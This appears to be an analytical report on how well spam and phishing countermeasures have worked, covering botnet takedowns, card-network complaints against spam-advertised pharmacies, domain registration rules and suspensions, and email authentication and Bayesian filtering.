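The takedowns did not necessarily cause the large increases in the table. The takedown of Grum, the third-largest spam botnet in mid-2012, was a complete success when measured by the number of Grum addresses sending spam. Grum's operators set up replacement servers in Ukraine, but those soon went offline too, and the number of addresses fell from about 120,000 a day to 21,505, according to Krebs on Security (2012). A month later, Spamhaus counted between 150 and 500 and considered Grum dead (*Spam botnets*, 2012).

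By then another botnet, Festi, had replaced all of Grum's spam. At its peak, Festi accounted for nearly 300,000 of the million infected addresses that Spamhaus saw in a day. But Festi had started growing around the end of June, weeks before the takedown, and much of the 49% increase might therefore have happened anyway. The model cannot be used to separate growth caused by a takedown from growth that was already under way.

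In January 2013 the Polish domain registry NASK took over 23 domain names that Virut's operators used, according to CERT Polska's *NASK shuts down dangerous Virut botnet domains* (2013). By early February it had taken 43, and it redirected the infected machines to a harmless server. CERT Polska's *Virut botnet report* (2013) counted an average of 270,000 addresses a day still trying to connect, almost half of them in Egypt, Pakistan and India. Virut sent spam, but it was also a loader, like the botnets that police attacked in later years, and criminals had been using it to install the Waledac spam program. Taking control of Virut would have stopped new installations without removing Waledac from machines that already had it. Spam was also much lower by 2013 than at its peak, so a 114% increase represents far fewer machines than it would have in 2008.

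### McColo measured in messages and in addresses

Edwards and colleagues' estimate for McColo is hard to reconcile with the other evidence. They found a fall of only 17%, followed by a rise to 45% above the starting level within six weeks, whereas Google's message counts fell by 70% and took four months to recover.

One possible explanation is that the number of spam-sending machines recovered before the number of messages did. Spamhaus expected the gangs to infect many new computers to replace the ones they had lost, and Google suspected that the gangs were building sturdier botnets that sent less spam. If 45% more addresses were sending only half as many messages, each address would have been sending about a third as much as before, on average.

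Edwards and colleagues report, however, that they repeated their analysis with messages per customer and got essentially the same results. This is a weaker objection than it seems, because the trap's message count is partly an estimate. Van Eeten, Bauer and colleagues (2010) used the same trap for an earlier study, *The Role of Internet Service Providers in Botnet Mitigation*. They explain that it refused connections from known spam sources, and they assumed that each refused connection would have delivered that day's average number of messages. More connections would therefore have raised the estimated message count, regardless of how many messages the machines would really have sent.

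The measured effect probably also depends on the choice of trap. Srizbi sent 30–45% of the spam at the Tokyo company that Mori and colleagues studied but only 11–15% at the Wisconsin university. A trap that received little spam from McColo's botnets would have recorded a small fall and a quick recovery. The model also gives each provider equal weight, so increases at many small providers can outweigh a decrease at a few large ones.

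The direct message counts are a better guide to how much spam mail servers had to handle. The 45% increase suggests that the supply of infected machines recovered quickly, not that the world received 45% more spam because McColo closed.

### Whether seizures last longer than disconnections

The two largest lasting falls in the table followed the only two takedowns in which someone physically seized servers. If the three lasting falls had been spread at random among the twelve takedowns, both seizures would have been followed by one about 1 time in 22. But this calculation overstates the evidence for a link, because the pattern was noticed only after the results were known, and the twelve takedowns differ in many ways. Edwards and colleagues call the link notable but do not claim that seizure caused the falls.

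The effects of the Bredolab and Rustock takedowns are also uncertain. The pharmacy programme SpamIt closed four weeks before the Bredolab takedown, and the model cannot separate the two effects. Some of the 17% fall may be due to the closure of SpamIt, which had paid spammers. The Coreflood takedown came four weeks after Rustock's and was followed by a 14% rise in spam. If the Rustock and Coreflood estimates cover successive weeks, they combine to 0.86 × 1.14 = 0.98, so spam would have been back to within 2% of its earlier level by late May. Both the Bredolab and Rustock takedowns also took place close to December 2010, when spam was entering a long decline for other reasons.

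The evidence for arrests is even weaker. The Bredolab takedown combined an arrest with a seizure, and the only takedown that used just an arrest, Hermes-Carberp, was followed by an increase.

Seizure might work better than disconnection because operators lose their servers. McColo's customers kept theirs and needed only a new connection, whereas Rustock's operators lost nearly all their control servers in a day, along with the domain names they might have fallen back on. If so, seizure worked because it cut every route to the infected machines at once, and disconnection can also do this, as it did with Grum. Grum never recovered, yet total spam still rose. Losing one botnet had little effect on the total as long as spammers could use another.

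### When the long decline began

Edwards and colleagues also used the model to find when the general behaviour of spam changed. They tried every pair of dates as dividing lines and kept the pair that fitted the data best, December 2010 and June 2012. Two dividing lines fitted significantly better than one or none, even after a penalty for added complexity. Spam at the trap began to fall in mid-2010, declined steadily after December 2010, spiked in mid-2012 and then declined further.

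The team concluded that takedowns were probably not the main cause, since their effects were mostly small or short-lived. They suggest that adaptive spam filters may explain the first break, and that Visa's stricter rules for merchants, introduced in 2011, may explain the second. These links rest on timing alone, because the model includes no measure of filtering or card payments, and the timing is not especially close. Google was already using such filters in 2006, more than four years before the first break, and the second break came some months after Visa's change.

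Other events fit the dates just as well. SpamIt closed in October 2010. Symantec estimated that Rustock was sending almost half of all spam at the end of that year. Rustock paused in late December and early January, and Microsoft shut it down in March 2011. Repeated takedowns may also have gradually made botnets more expensive to run, and a model limited to the six weeks after each takedown would not capture that effect.

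Part of the decline may reflect spammers' choice of methods. After mid-2012, Spamhaus recorded a brief rise in spam while the trap recorded a continuing fall. Van Eeten and colleagues note that the trap sits on a small, fairly old domain and that spammers who do not use botnets tend to target fresher addresses. Edwards and colleagues cite evidence that better filters led spammers to hack people's email accounts. Spam from a hacked account reaches recipients through the account's mail provider, so a spammer who switched from a botnet to hacked accounts could disappear from the data without sending less spam.

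## Card payments for goods sold by spam

Spammers who lost a botnet could usually hire another, but the shops they advertised had few ways to collect customers' money. At one large pharmacy programme, cards brought in over 95% of revenue. From late 2011, brand owners and Visa tried to cut such shops off from the banks that handled their card payments.

### How a card payment reaches an online pharmacy

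An affiliate brings the customer to the shop, but the affiliate programme runs the billing page. All of a programme's affiliates, with their thousands of domain names, therefore depend on the same few merchant accounts, which are arrangements with acquiring banks that let a business accept cards.

When a customer enters a card number, the programme passes it to its acquiring bank. The acquiring bank sends a request through a card network, such as Visa, to the issuing bank, which gave the customer the card. The request identifies the acquiring bank, its country, the amount and the merchant category code, a four-digit number for the type of business (5912 for pharmacies). If the issuing bank approves, it sets the money aside and transfers it to the acquiring bank about a day later. Payment companies often stand between the merchant and the acquiring bank, and some criminal ones pass many shops'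 sales through accounts held by shell companies.

Customers can dispute a charge months later, and if the merchant has disappeared, the acquiring bank has to refund them. Banks therefore charge risky merchants more. An ordinary shop may pay under 2% of each sale and a high-risk one 10% or more. Banks also keep a holdback, typically 10% of a high-risk merchant's revenue for 90 to 180 days:

money held back = 10% × monthly sales × 3 to 6 months

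A programme with sales of $1 million a month would have between $300,000 and $600,000 in holdback, which is about two to four months' profit at RX-Promotion's profit margin. The bank can take fines out of this money, and a merchant accused of a crime may lose all of it.

### Three banks for 95% of the spam

ICSI's *Click Trajectories* study examined which of a spam shop's suppliers would be hardest to replace. The team collected almost a billion links from spam between August and October 2010 and visited sites on domains that accounted for 98% of them. It identified 45 affiliate programmes and shop brands that sold medicines, software or imitation luxury goods, then tried to buy from the main ones with prepaid Visa cards. Issuing banks authorised 76 of the 120 attempted purchases, and the card issuer's records showed which acquiring bank had handled each.

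The 76 purchases went through only 13 acquiring banks. Three of these, in Azerbaijan, Latvia and St Kitts and Nevis, served the shops behind about 95% of the spam for these goods. Domain registration and hosting were also fairly concentrated, so concentration alone did not make banks the best target. The three kinds of supplier differed more in how easily a shop could replace them.

| Resource | Largest supplier's share | Alternatives | Replacement |
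|---|---|---|---|
| Domain names | Almost 40% | About 900 accredited registrars | Minutes; under $1 each in bulk |
| Web hosting | Just over 10% | Thousands of companies and millions of hijacked machines | On demand; from $30 a month |
| Acquiring bank | Over 60% | Few banks that knowingly accept high-risk merchants | Days or weeks, plus any lost holdback |

The team kept ordering for another four months. Many programmes changed banks during that time, but most moved to one the team had already seen. Only one new bank appeared, in Azerbaijan, but three large pharmacy programmes moved to it.

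The 95% figure is an estimated share of spam, not of sales. The team identified each programme's bank through a few purchases and assumed that every shop in the programme used it. They found only two exceptions. Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) added that a significant portion of spam did not sell goods, and that spammers had recovered from earlier setbacks.

ICSI proposed that American issuing banks refuse certain kinds of payment to the acquiring banks that served spammers, as they already did for some online gambling. Pressing the acquiring banks themselves seemed likely to be too slow, because a programme could probably find a new bank first, but Visa and the brand owners tried it.

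### Visa's rules and the complaint procedure

In June 2011, Visa classified pharmacy sales as high risk and raised the fines for banks that broke its rules. A bank now needed $100 million in equity capital to sign up new high-risk online merchants. From December, payment companies that served such merchants also had to register. Visa could ultimately bar a bank from offering merchant accounts.

Visa's contracts already prohibited sales that were illegal in the customer's country. To use this rule, a brand owner bought a suspected fake and sent the evidence to Visa, directly or through the International AntiCounterfeiting Coalition, a trade body. Visa traced the purchase to the acquiring bank and warned it. According to Krebs on Security (2012), a bank that did not contest the complaint had to prevent further sales or pay increasing fines.

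For *Priceless* (2012), McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues attempted 676 orders over two years from 25 pharmacy programmes and 15 sellers of counterfeit software, and 429 succeeded. They also obtained the dates and targets of about 170 complaints that brand owners made from November 2011 onwards. In all but a handful of cases, the merchant account was out of use within 30 days of the complaint. The test purchase behind each complaint cost a few tens of dollars.

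### What happened after an account closed

Closing an account is useful only if the programme cannot easily replace it. So for each account that went out of use, McCoy and colleagues looked at their next successful order from the same programme, if there was one.

| Accounts that went out of use | Next order at the same bank | Next order at a different bank | No later order succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
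| Pharmacy, no complaint (141) | 49 (35%) | 66 (47%) | 26 (18%) |
| Pharmacy, complaint (32) | 3 (9%) | 25 (78%) | 4 (13%) |
| Software, no complaint (44) | 18 (41%) | 18 (41%) | 8 (18%) |
| Software, complaint (16) | 2 (13%) | 8 (50%) | 6 (38%) |
| All, no complaint (185) | 67 (36%) | 84 (45%) | 34 (18%) |
| All, complaint (48) | 5 (10%) | 33 (69%) | 10 (21%) |

Complaints made programmes change banks. After a complaint, programmes replaced only about one account in ten with another at the same bank, compared with more than one in three when there was no complaint. If complaints had no effect, a difference this large would occur by chance only about once in a thousand times.

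There is much less evidence that complaints stopped sales. Across both trades, orders ended after 21% of accounts with a complaint and 18% of those without. The difference comes entirely from software, where the figures were 38% and 18%. Among pharmacies, orders ended slightly less often after a complaint.

Even the result for software is based on only six accounts. If three of those programmes had found another bank, the rate would have been 19%, almost the same as without complaints. Chance alone would produce a gap as large as the observed one about one time in six, and that calculation treats the accounts as independent, although several programmes probably shared a payment company.

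The last column is also an imperfect measure of closure. A programme that lost four accounts in a row and then shut down would count as three moves and one stop, which makes closures look rarer. But some programmes refused orders from suspected test buyers, and some accounts closed so near the end of the study that the team had little time to place another order, both of which make closures look more common. The comparison group may have been under pressure too, since the team knew of only some of the complaints.

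### Why software sellers were more vulnerable

Other evidence suggests that the effect on software sellers was real. In November 2011, a large software company began complaining about every programme that sold its products and pursued each new account they opened. A bank that accepted one of these sellers could therefore expect a complaint almost at once. The sellers were also unusually dependent on a few banks, with 13 programmes using only four.

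Soon afterwards, three of those four banks no longer handled payments for the software sellers, and the programmes tried eleven others. One programme, OEMPay, told its affiliates that it was closing until it found new processing. McCoy and colleagues still completed some orders, so a forum user exaggerated in writing that all the software programmes had closed. Complaints did not cause all of the disruption, because a Baltic banking crisis affected Latvijas Krajbanka, one of the original four banks, at about the same time.

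Pharmacy programmes were more numerous and more profitable, and the complaints against them were less thorough. PharmCash, a medium-sized programme, began with one bank account in Mauritius and one in Georgia. Both went out of use within two months of complaints in mid-November 2011. PharmCash stayed in business by opening a new account at each bank and, when it lost those after another round of complaints, moving to two large Chinese banks.

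Staying open could still be expensive. The manager of one pharmacy programme wrote on a Russian forum that Visa had begun imposing fines of $25,000 for each domain that offered brands such as Viagra, and that every sizeable programme had paid at least hundreds of thousands of dollars. The manager was explaining to forum members why card payments had become unreliable, and so may have had reason to exaggerate. But Stefan Savage, one of the researchers behind *Priceless*, gave a similar account in the comments on the Krebs on Security article. He wrote that processing fees for online pharmacies had roughly doubled and that two of the programmes his team had studied were "basically shut down".

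At RX-Promotion's 2010 costs, such a doubling would have removed about four-fifths of the owners' profit. Savage expected the surviving programmes to recover some of the cost by paying affiliates less, which would have made each spam message less profitable for the sender. A programme could cut these payments only if its affiliates had no better offer elsewhere.

### How the programmes adapted

A brand owner must complete a purchase to find a merchant account, so programmes tried to recognise test buyers. Some rejected cards from particular issuing banks, and one hid its Visa option from American visitors. Fourteen pharmacy programmes telephoned customers before accepting orders, though some had done so since 2010 and the calls also helped to detect stolen cards. Others asked for a driving licence or a prescription. These checks also drove away real customers. After RxPayouts began to require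 photo identification in January 2012, one affiliate complained that only about 10% of orders went through. A few programmes sold only to existing customers, but repeat orders had made up just 30% of sales at one pharmacy programme.

Programmes could also remove the complainant's products. Two software sellers did this and kept their banks, even though they still sold counterfeits of other companies' software. Several pharmacies replaced Viagra with its generic form, sildenafil citrate, and risked losing customers who did not recognise the name.

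False category codes became much more common after Visa classified the codes for pharmacy sales as high risk. In 2010, almost 90% of pharmacy sales had the correct code. Over an eight-month period after the change, nearly half of sales had a false one, such as cosmetics or groceries, and by the last two months of the study the share was close to 70%. McCoy and colleagues traced one software purchase to the account of a Spanish car rental agency. A false code hides the sale from a bank that relies on the code, but it also makes the account easier to close, because miscoding is itself a violation that anyone can report, not only the brand owner.

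Some programmes tried to do without cards by offering bank transfers, Western Union, cash on delivery, PayPal and Bitcoin. PayPal was not a safe alternative for criminals either, and *Stress Testing the Booters* (2015) describes how it later closed accounts belonging to booters. The larger problem was that few customers would use an unfamiliar payment method to buy something they could get elsewhere with a card. According to Savage, sales fell by about 90% when a programme lost Visa and Mastercard. He expected only buyers desperate for drugs such as oxycodone and frightened ransomware victims to learn an unfamiliar way to pay.

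### Who can complain, and who decides

The method works only where victims or customers pay by card. It affects spam that spreads malware or steals passwords only by making botnets less profitable overall. It also depends on someone who has the right to complain. Under Visa's procedure, only a brand's owner could complain that a shop was selling counterfeits. A company had little reason to act against a shop that no longer sold its products, and nobody owned the trademark on a generic name.

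Governments can act without a brand owner. Truth in Advertising's *FTC Actions against Payment Processors* counts 43 federal lawsuits the FTC has brought since 2001 over card payment processing. But RUSI (2019), a British security think tank, found little sign of official attention to the problem beyond the FTC's cases. There were no verifiable estimates of how widespread it was.

Supporters of the method value its speed. Savage noted that it "doesn't require a judge", but this also means no court checks whether a complaint is justified. The bank decides whether to contest the complaint, and if it earns little from the merchant, it may find closing the account easier. The programme manager's forum post suggests that some banks stopped accepting online pharmacies altogether. If so, lawful pharmacies may also have lost access to those banks.

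It is also unclear which sales in this trade are lawful. Chlumecký and Bever note in *The Dark Prescription* (2025) that Americans often buy cheaper medicines from Canadian pharmacies. These imports are technically illegal, but the authorities often tolerate them for personal use. ICSI was not sure that the sales broke any law in the countries where the acquiring banks were based. A card network that enforces the strict rule worldwide therefore blocks sales that some governments have chosen not to stop. This objection is much weaker for counterfeit software, or for pills whose contents nobody has checked.

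### Whether the effect lasted

Later evidence comes mainly from counterfeit luxury goods, which spammers also advertised. The anti-counterfeiting coalition said that between 2012 and 2015 it had helped close more than 4,900 payment accounts serving 200,000 websites (Los Angeles Times, 2015). That figure doesn't show the effect of the closures, because it doesn't count the accounts that sellers opened as replacements.

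Damon McCoy, who was lead author on *Priceless*, later made more than 300 purchases for luxury brands. *Spam Trail Leads to China's Three Largest Banks* (Simonite, 2016) reports that 97% of them went through three banks. By that measure the trade was as concentrated as it had been in 2010. But WUSF's *How Major Chinese Banks Help Sell Knock-Offs* (2016) reports that after complaints closed their accounts, shops quickly reappeared, often with the same web address and the same bank. In the earlier study, programmes could rarely return to the same bank after a complaint.

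The size of the banks may explain the difference. Visa's fines started at $5,000 and rose to $200,000 for repeat offenders, which is very little for Bank of China. Visa could threaten to expel a small bank in the Caucasus, but McCoy thought it could not press the three Chinese banks too hard because they gave it access to an enormous market. A resource controlled by a few suppliers is not a useful chokepoint if nobody can put pressure on them. However, the two studies covered different goods, so the contrast does not prove that complaints had become less effective against pharmacies.

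Sellers also began to buy protection from specialists. *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing* (McCoy, 2016) describes payment companies that served counterfeiters, filtered out test purchases and shared blacklists of suspected investigators. McCoy told Jacob (2018), in *New York University Scientists Trace Cybercrime Banking Networks*, that they knew how to set up shell companies and open accounts in the shell companies' names. A shop that used such a payment company no longer had to find a new bank itself, so it could switch banks more easily. McCoy still considered payments a better target than websites, because someone had to pay for the replacement companies and accounts.

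Banks have looked for ways to detect these shops without buying anything. *Merchant Category Identification Using Credit Card Transactions* (2020) proposes inferring a merchant's real business from its pattern of sales, which is harder to disguise than a category code. According to LegitScript's *Zombie Transaction Launderers* (2023), sellers that lose an account often come back, and they keep accounts with several payment companies to limit the disruption. LegitScript has an interest in describing these sellers as persistent because it sells services to detect them, but 33Drugs, one of the pharmacy programmes in *Priceless*, was already using four banks at once in 2011.

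No study has measured how much the payment campaign reduced total sales or spam, so its part in the decline of spam after mid-2012 remains unknown. Illegal pharmacies survived. Chlumecký and Bever found at least 5,000 domains that they attributed to a single operation, with about 60 domains for its payment pages. Most of the shops sent customers to those pages, which accepted card details and typically offered a 10% discount for paying in cryptocurrency. High-risk merchants pay about that much for card processing, so the discount may mean that cards are still expensive for these sellers. The sellers could also prefer cryptocurrency because customers cannot reverse the payment. Chlumecký and Bever completed no real purchases, so they could not tell whether the operation had a bank behind it or was simply collecting card numbers.

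## Domain registration rules and suspensions

A spam shop that kept its bank account still needed a working domain name so customers could reach it. Names were cheap, but spammers constantly needed new ones. Since 2009, registries, registrars and ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates the domain name system, have tried to make names harder to buy or to suspend them faster.

### How a name is sold and suspended

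The buyer, or registrant, chooses an unused name and pays a registrar. The registrar sends the order to the registry, which adds the name to its zone file, the master list of working names with the same ending. ICANN's contracts cover generic endings such as .com and .top. National registries run country-code endings such as .cn and set their own rules.

A registrar or registry can suspend a domain name by placing it on hold, which removes it from the zone file. Links to the name then fail for everyone, whereas a blocklist protects only people whose mail provider or browser uses it. A registrant who expects a suspension can move the name to another registrar first.

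Blocklists catch domain names quickly, so spammers need many of them, as do phishers, who imitate banks and other companies to steal passwords. *Understanding the Domain Registration Behavior of Spammers* (Hao, Thomas and colleagues) followed 12.8 million new .com names over five months of 2012 and found that 134,455 later turned up in spam or on blocklists. More than 60% of the .com names that reached the study's spam trap appeared there on only one day each. Spammers tended to buy in batches, and ten registrars sold 70% of the spammers' names but only about 20% of all new .com names.

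### China's paperwork rule, December 2009

For much of 2007 and 2008, buyers could get a .cn name for one yuan, about 15 US cents. Spammers used so many of these names that some foreign networks began to refuse any mail containing a .cn link. From 14 December 2009, the Chinese registry, CNNIC, required paper documents from buyers and placed restrictions on sales to individuals and to customers of foreign registrars. The lowest price also rose to about 69 yuan, or $10.

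*On the Effects of Registrar-level Intervention* (Liu, Levchenko and colleagues, 2011) traced the effect through three collections of spam, a blocklist and the registration dates of 1,000 spam-advertised names. Within days, spammers had almost stopped registering .cn names. Their registrations under .ru, the Russian ending, jumped at once and by mid-January had reached the previous .cn level. Spammers kept linking to .cn names for another six weeks, probably using names they already held, and then switched to .ru within a week. On some days in early 2010, 40% of spam contained a .ru link, according to Symantec research reported by Virus Bulletin (2010).

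Liu and colleagues concluded that the total volume of spam was unchanged. But they graphed the number of distinct domain names, not messages, and the Rustock botnet was spreading large numbers of random .com names at the time, so they could have missed a small fall in volume. The clearest benefit was to lawful owners of .cn names, whose mail was less likely to be filtered.

It is harder to say which part of the new policy drove spammers away. Spamhaus' *Congratulations to CNNIC (China)* (2009) had predicted little effect, because CNNIC gave buyers with suspect documents a week to correct them, and a domain used for spam was useless after a few days anyway. Spammers left regardless, which may mean that the price mattered more than the paperwork. But both changed at about the same time, and much of the fall came before CNNIC announced the rule. Liu and colleagues suggest that this was because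 some spammers had inside knowledge.

### eNom's suspensions, 2010

Critics had long accused eNom, one of the largest registrars, of ignoring complaints about illegal pharmacies. In September 2010 eNom agreed to work with one of those critics, LegitScript, to identify these pharmacies. Liu and colleagues followed 14,286 .com names that pharmacy spam had advertised between 20 September and 31 October, of which 1,223 were at eNom. By late January eNom had suspended 825 of these, and registrants had moved 151 to other registrars. Of the names that moved, 100 belonged to RX-Promotion and went to Realtime over three days in October, probably because RX-Promotion was trying to save them. Another 190 of the eNom names still worked, and 57 had dropped out of the .com zone file.

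eNom thus suspended two thirds of its share, but its share was only 9% of the total:

825 / 14,286 = 5.8%

Even 6% probably overstates what the agreement achieved. At other registrars, 47% of the pharmacy names had left the zone file before they expired. At eNom, 72% were either suspended or missing. If 47% of eNom's names would have disappeared anyway, the agreement removed about 310 extra names, or 2% of the total.

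Most of the suspensions also came too late. A suspension prevents only later orders, and research that Liu and colleagues cite found that the Storm botnet's names had an average life of less than six days. eNom suspended most of the 825 names on 22 December, more than seven weeks after the period in which the researchers had seen the spam. By then, few of the names can still have been bringing in many orders. Even at $10 each, replacing all of them would have cost about $8,000.

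Registrars now often act faster against phishing. *INFERMAL* (Nosyk, Korczyński and colleagues, 2025) found that phishing names stayed up for about an hour on average after reaching a blocklist, but it counted only names that a registrar or registry took down within a month. *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (Lim, Mok and colleagues, 2025) put the average at 11.5 days. Even an hour may be too long, since earlier research cited in the second paper suggests that 75% of victims may reach a phishing site before blocklists list it.

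### Freenom stops giving names away

Freenom ran five country-code endings, including Tokelau's .tk and Mali's .ml, and gave most names away for free. These domains were used in 14% of phishing attacks worldwide, according to the Cybercrime Information Center's *Phishing Landscape 2023* (2023). In December 2022, Meta sued Freenom for ignoring complaints. Freenom stopped accepting new registrations early in 2023 and later agreed to leave the domain business.

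Phishing under its endings collapsed. In November 2022 Freenom had accounted for 60% of phishing names under country-code endings. By the following May its share was below 15%, as Krebs on Security (2023) reported. Lim and colleagues counted the names that phishers had registered themselves, as opposed to hacked websites:

| Ending | 2021 (from July) | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 (to October) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
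| .tk (Freenom) | 779 | 10,931 | 1,802 | 52 |
| .cn | 1,639 | 9,234 | 2,045 | 7,060 |
| .top | 2,735 | 12,792 | 19,519 | 18,968 |
| .shop | 764 | 2,790 | 5,905 | 11,081 |

Phishers used even more .cn names in 2022, when Freenom's were still free, so the link Lim and colleagues draw between Freenom's closure and the rise of .cn in 2024 is doubtful. The growth of .top and .shop, where a name can cost as little as $1, is better evidence that the closure pushed phishers to other domains. Phishers also turned to services that let anyone set up a site under the service's own domain, without registering one. Interisle's *Phishing Landscape 2024* (2024) reports that attacks hosted this way rose by 51% in a year, to 24% of the total.

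Losing Freenom's 14% would by itself have meant about 260,000 fewer attacks a year, but the total rose by nearly 50,000 in the year to April 2024, to just under 1.9 million. That rise was small by recent standards. Interisle's *Phishing Landscape 2025* (2025) puts the growth since 2021 at 182%, which implies only about 700,000 attacks in 2021, so most of the increase came before Freenom closed. The closure may have slowed the growth of phishing, but annual totals are too coarse to separate its effect from other causes.

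An earlier Meta lawsuit, against the registrar Namecheap, had a similar result. After Namecheap settled in April 2022, the number of new phishing names sold through it fell by more than half in the next quarter, but the total number of phishing names kept rising. Interisle's Dave Piscitello told Krebs on Security that phishers buy hundreds or thousands of names during a cheap promotion, use them up and move to another supplier.

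The .tk shutdown also harmed Freenom's lawful customers. Netcraft's *Cloudflare loses 22% of its domains in Freenom .tk shutdown* describes users' surprise when their free domain names stopped working, though few popular websites used .tk.

### ICANN's contract duties since 2024

ICANN's contracts did not cover Freenom's domain endings. For generic endings, ICANN has since 5 April 2024 required registries and registrars to act promptly when they have good evidence that someone is using a name for abuse. ICANN's *Responses to the GNSO Council DNS Abuse Small Team* (2025) defines abuse as malware, botnets, phishing and pharming (secretly redirecting people to fake sites), plus spam that delivers any of these. That definition would not cover an ordinary online pill shop of the kind eNom suspended.

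ICANN's main example of success is .top. After ICANN took action against the .top registry, the registry introduced new procedures, and hundreds of thousands of domain names went out of use. ICANN reports a marked fall in abuse under .top. Overall, however, the number of domain names used for phishing rose by 38%, to over 1.5 million, in the first full year of the new duties, according to the Journal of Cyber Policy's *Phishing Rises to New High of Nearly 2 Million Attacks*.

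The registrar NiceNIC reports in *ICANN Reports Two Years of DNS Abuse Enforcement* (2026) that ICANN had opened nearly 530 investigations by April 2026, which led directly to action against more than 25,000 domain names. Interisle's *Malicious Registrations in the Domain Name Market* (2026) found that 8.5 million of the nearly 85 million generic names registered in 2025 were on blocklists by the following May. The number of names acted on through two years of investigations equals about 0.3% of that one year's blocklisted names. This comparison is somewhat unfair to ICANN because it leaves out names that registrars suspended on their own to comply with the rule. A participant on ICANN's gnso-dnsabuse-pdp mailing list (2026) also objected that a blocklist entry is closer to hearsay than to proof of abuse.

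The contracts do little to stop criminals from buying names. ICANN does not limit bulk registration, and registrars have 15 days to verify a buyer's contact details, by which time most spam names have served their purpose. ICANN's policy body has started work on a rule that would make a registrar investigate a customer's other names after finding one abusive name. This could expose more abusive names because criminals tend to buy in batches. The working group aims to publish its first report by February 2027, according to GAC's *DNS Abuse Mitigation*, a briefing for the committee that represents governments at ICANN. The policy body has postponed work on safeguards for automated bulk ordering.

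### Price, bulk buying and abuse

The *INFERMAL* study, which ICANN funded, is the most detailed attempt to explain why criminals prefer certain registrars. Nosyk and colleagues collected 14,474 names that phishers had registered in 2023–24 and counted them for each combination of registrar and ending. They then related the counts to prices and services:

ln(expected phishing names) = constant + b₁ × price + b₂ × discount + other features

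Like the model for botnet takedowns, this one uses logarithms. The coefficient for discounts was 0.40, so each extra dollar of discount was associated with 49% more phishing domain names (e^0.40 = 1.49).

| Feature | Difference in phishing names |
|---|---|
| Price $1 lower | +7% |
| Discount $1 larger | +49% |
| Free web hosting | +88% |
| Automated registration or account creation | +401% |
| Restrictions on who may register | −63% |
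| Email or phone check before purchase | −70% |

Suspension speed made almost no difference to where phishers bought domains. The large figure for discounts may partly reflect other practices of registrars that run promotions. ICANN's *Insights and Clarifications on the INFERMAL Study* (2025) warns that all these figures are correlations, and that the 401% in particular depends on the other variables in the model.

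Taken at face value, the price coefficient implies that a $10 increase would halve the number of phishing names (e^(−0.07 × 10) = 0.50). Spam registrations under .cn fell much further after a similar increase, which suggests that the paperwork rule also had some effect. The bigger limitation is that the study compares sellers with one another. If phishers move from an expensive registrar to a cheap one, the estimated effect of price will be large even if they buy just as many names. The estimate therefore can't be used to predict what would happen if every registrar raised its prices together.

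### Whether a worldwide rule would work

Liu and colleagues concluded that local rules were likely to be ineffective and that ICANN should impose stricter registration rules worldwide, perhaps requiring photo identification. The later cases support their conclusion about local rules. Phishers who lost Freenom or Namecheap had plenty of alternatives, as spammers did when they left .cn.

No one has tested the other half, and ICANN could not impose such a rule on its own because its contracts do not cover country-code domains such as .cn, .ru and .tk. Even if every country adopted the rule, criminals could still use hacked websites and free services that need no registration. Lim and colleagues estimate that only about two thirds of the domain names in their data were registered for phishing.

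A worldwide minimum price would have uneven effects. A floor of $10 would make a $1 name ten times as expensive, but it would raise the price of a .com name, now about $6, by only about two-thirds. Phishers use .com more than any other ending, so many of them evidently think a familiar ending is worth paying for. Identity checks vary in quality. Denmark's .dk and China's .cn both require them, yet ICANN notes that .dk has little abuse while .cn remains among the most abused endings. Criminals can also register with stolen identities.

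Lawful registrants would bear most of the burden. If criminals buy between 10% and 20% of new generic names, as Interisle estimates, each dollar added to the price would cost everyone else roughly $70 million a year. Identity checks take time and exclude people without the right documents, such as .cn buyers who had no business licence. Figures in the *INFERMAL* study suggest that such checks also deter legitimate buyers, although ICANN says they did not appear to. Restrictions were associated with 63% fewer phishing names but only 19% lower odds that a given name was malicious. For both to hold, lawful registrations would also have to fall by about half (0.37 / 0.81 = 0.46). This inference is rough because it combines two different models and because some restricted endings, such as .abogado for lawyers, are small by design.

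Limiting automated ordering to customers the registrar has vetted would probably inconvenience lawful buyers less, because someone who wants a single name can order it by hand. Some registrars already limit automated ordering this way. A phisher who needs hundreds of names would have to pass the check or place the orders one at a time, but could still turn to a registrar that kept automated ordering open to everyone.

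## Mail filtering and sender authentication

Registrars often suspend a domain name only after most of the victims have clicked. A mail provider can act earlier, because every message passes through its servers before the recipient sees it. The provider also doesn't need to identify the sender or persuade a court, bank or registry to help. In the profit formula, filtering reduces the share of messages delivered.

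### What happens to a message on arrival

The receiving server first checks the sending computer's internet address against a blocklist. Blocklist operators find spam sources partly with bait accounts, and the server can refuse a listed sender before receiving the message. Blocklists worked well against botnets because an infected home computer rarely has a good reason to deliver mail directly to strangers' servers. Some internet providers also isolate customers whose machines are infected. Blocklists are much less useful against a server that sends both spam and wanted mail.

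Email lets senders write any address they like in the "From" line, so the server next checks whether the message really comes from the domain it names. There are three checks:

| Check | What the domain's owner publishes | What the receiving server checks |
|---|---|---|
| SPF | A list of servers that may send its mail | Whether the sending server is on the list for the return address, which readers rarely see |
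| DKIM | A public key | Whether the message has a valid digital signature from the domain and nobody has altered the signed parts |
| DMARC | An instruction to deliver, junk or refuse mail that fails | Whether the domain in the visible "From" line matches one that passed SPF or DKIM |

Suppose a phisher sends mail from their own domain but puts a bank's address in the "From" line. SPF and DKIM may both pass if the phisher's domain is set up correctly, but DMARC fails because that domain isn't the bank's. If the phisher instead buys a domain name that resembles the bank's and uses it throughout, all three checks pass. Passing these checks therefore doesn't show that a sender is honest, but it lets a filter judge the domain by its past behaviour without confusing its mail with an impostor's.

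A content classifier then sorts the message into the inbox or the junk folder. When recipients click "report spam", the provider uses those reports to retrain the classifier and lower the sending domain's reputation.

### From word counts to a probability

The classic content classifier is a Bayesian filter, which counts how often each word appears in known spam and in known legitimate mail. Suppose 45% of incoming mail is spam, so the odds that a new message is spam are 45 to 55, or 0.82. The message contains "pills", which appears in 8% of spam and 0.2% of legitimate mail, and is therefore 40 times as common in spam. It also contains "discount", which appears in 15% of spam and 3% of legitimate mail, a ratio of 5. The filter multiplies:

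odds of spam = 0.82 × 40 × 5 = 164

probability of spam = 164 / (164 + 1) = 99.4%

If the spammer adds the word "meeting", which is 20 times as common in legitimate mail as in spam, the odds that the message is spam fall to 8.2 to 1, a probability of 89%. A filter that blocks only messages above 95% would let this one through. The calculation also treats each word as independent evidence, although "pills" and "discount" often occur together, so the filter's probabilities tend to be too close to 0% or 100%.

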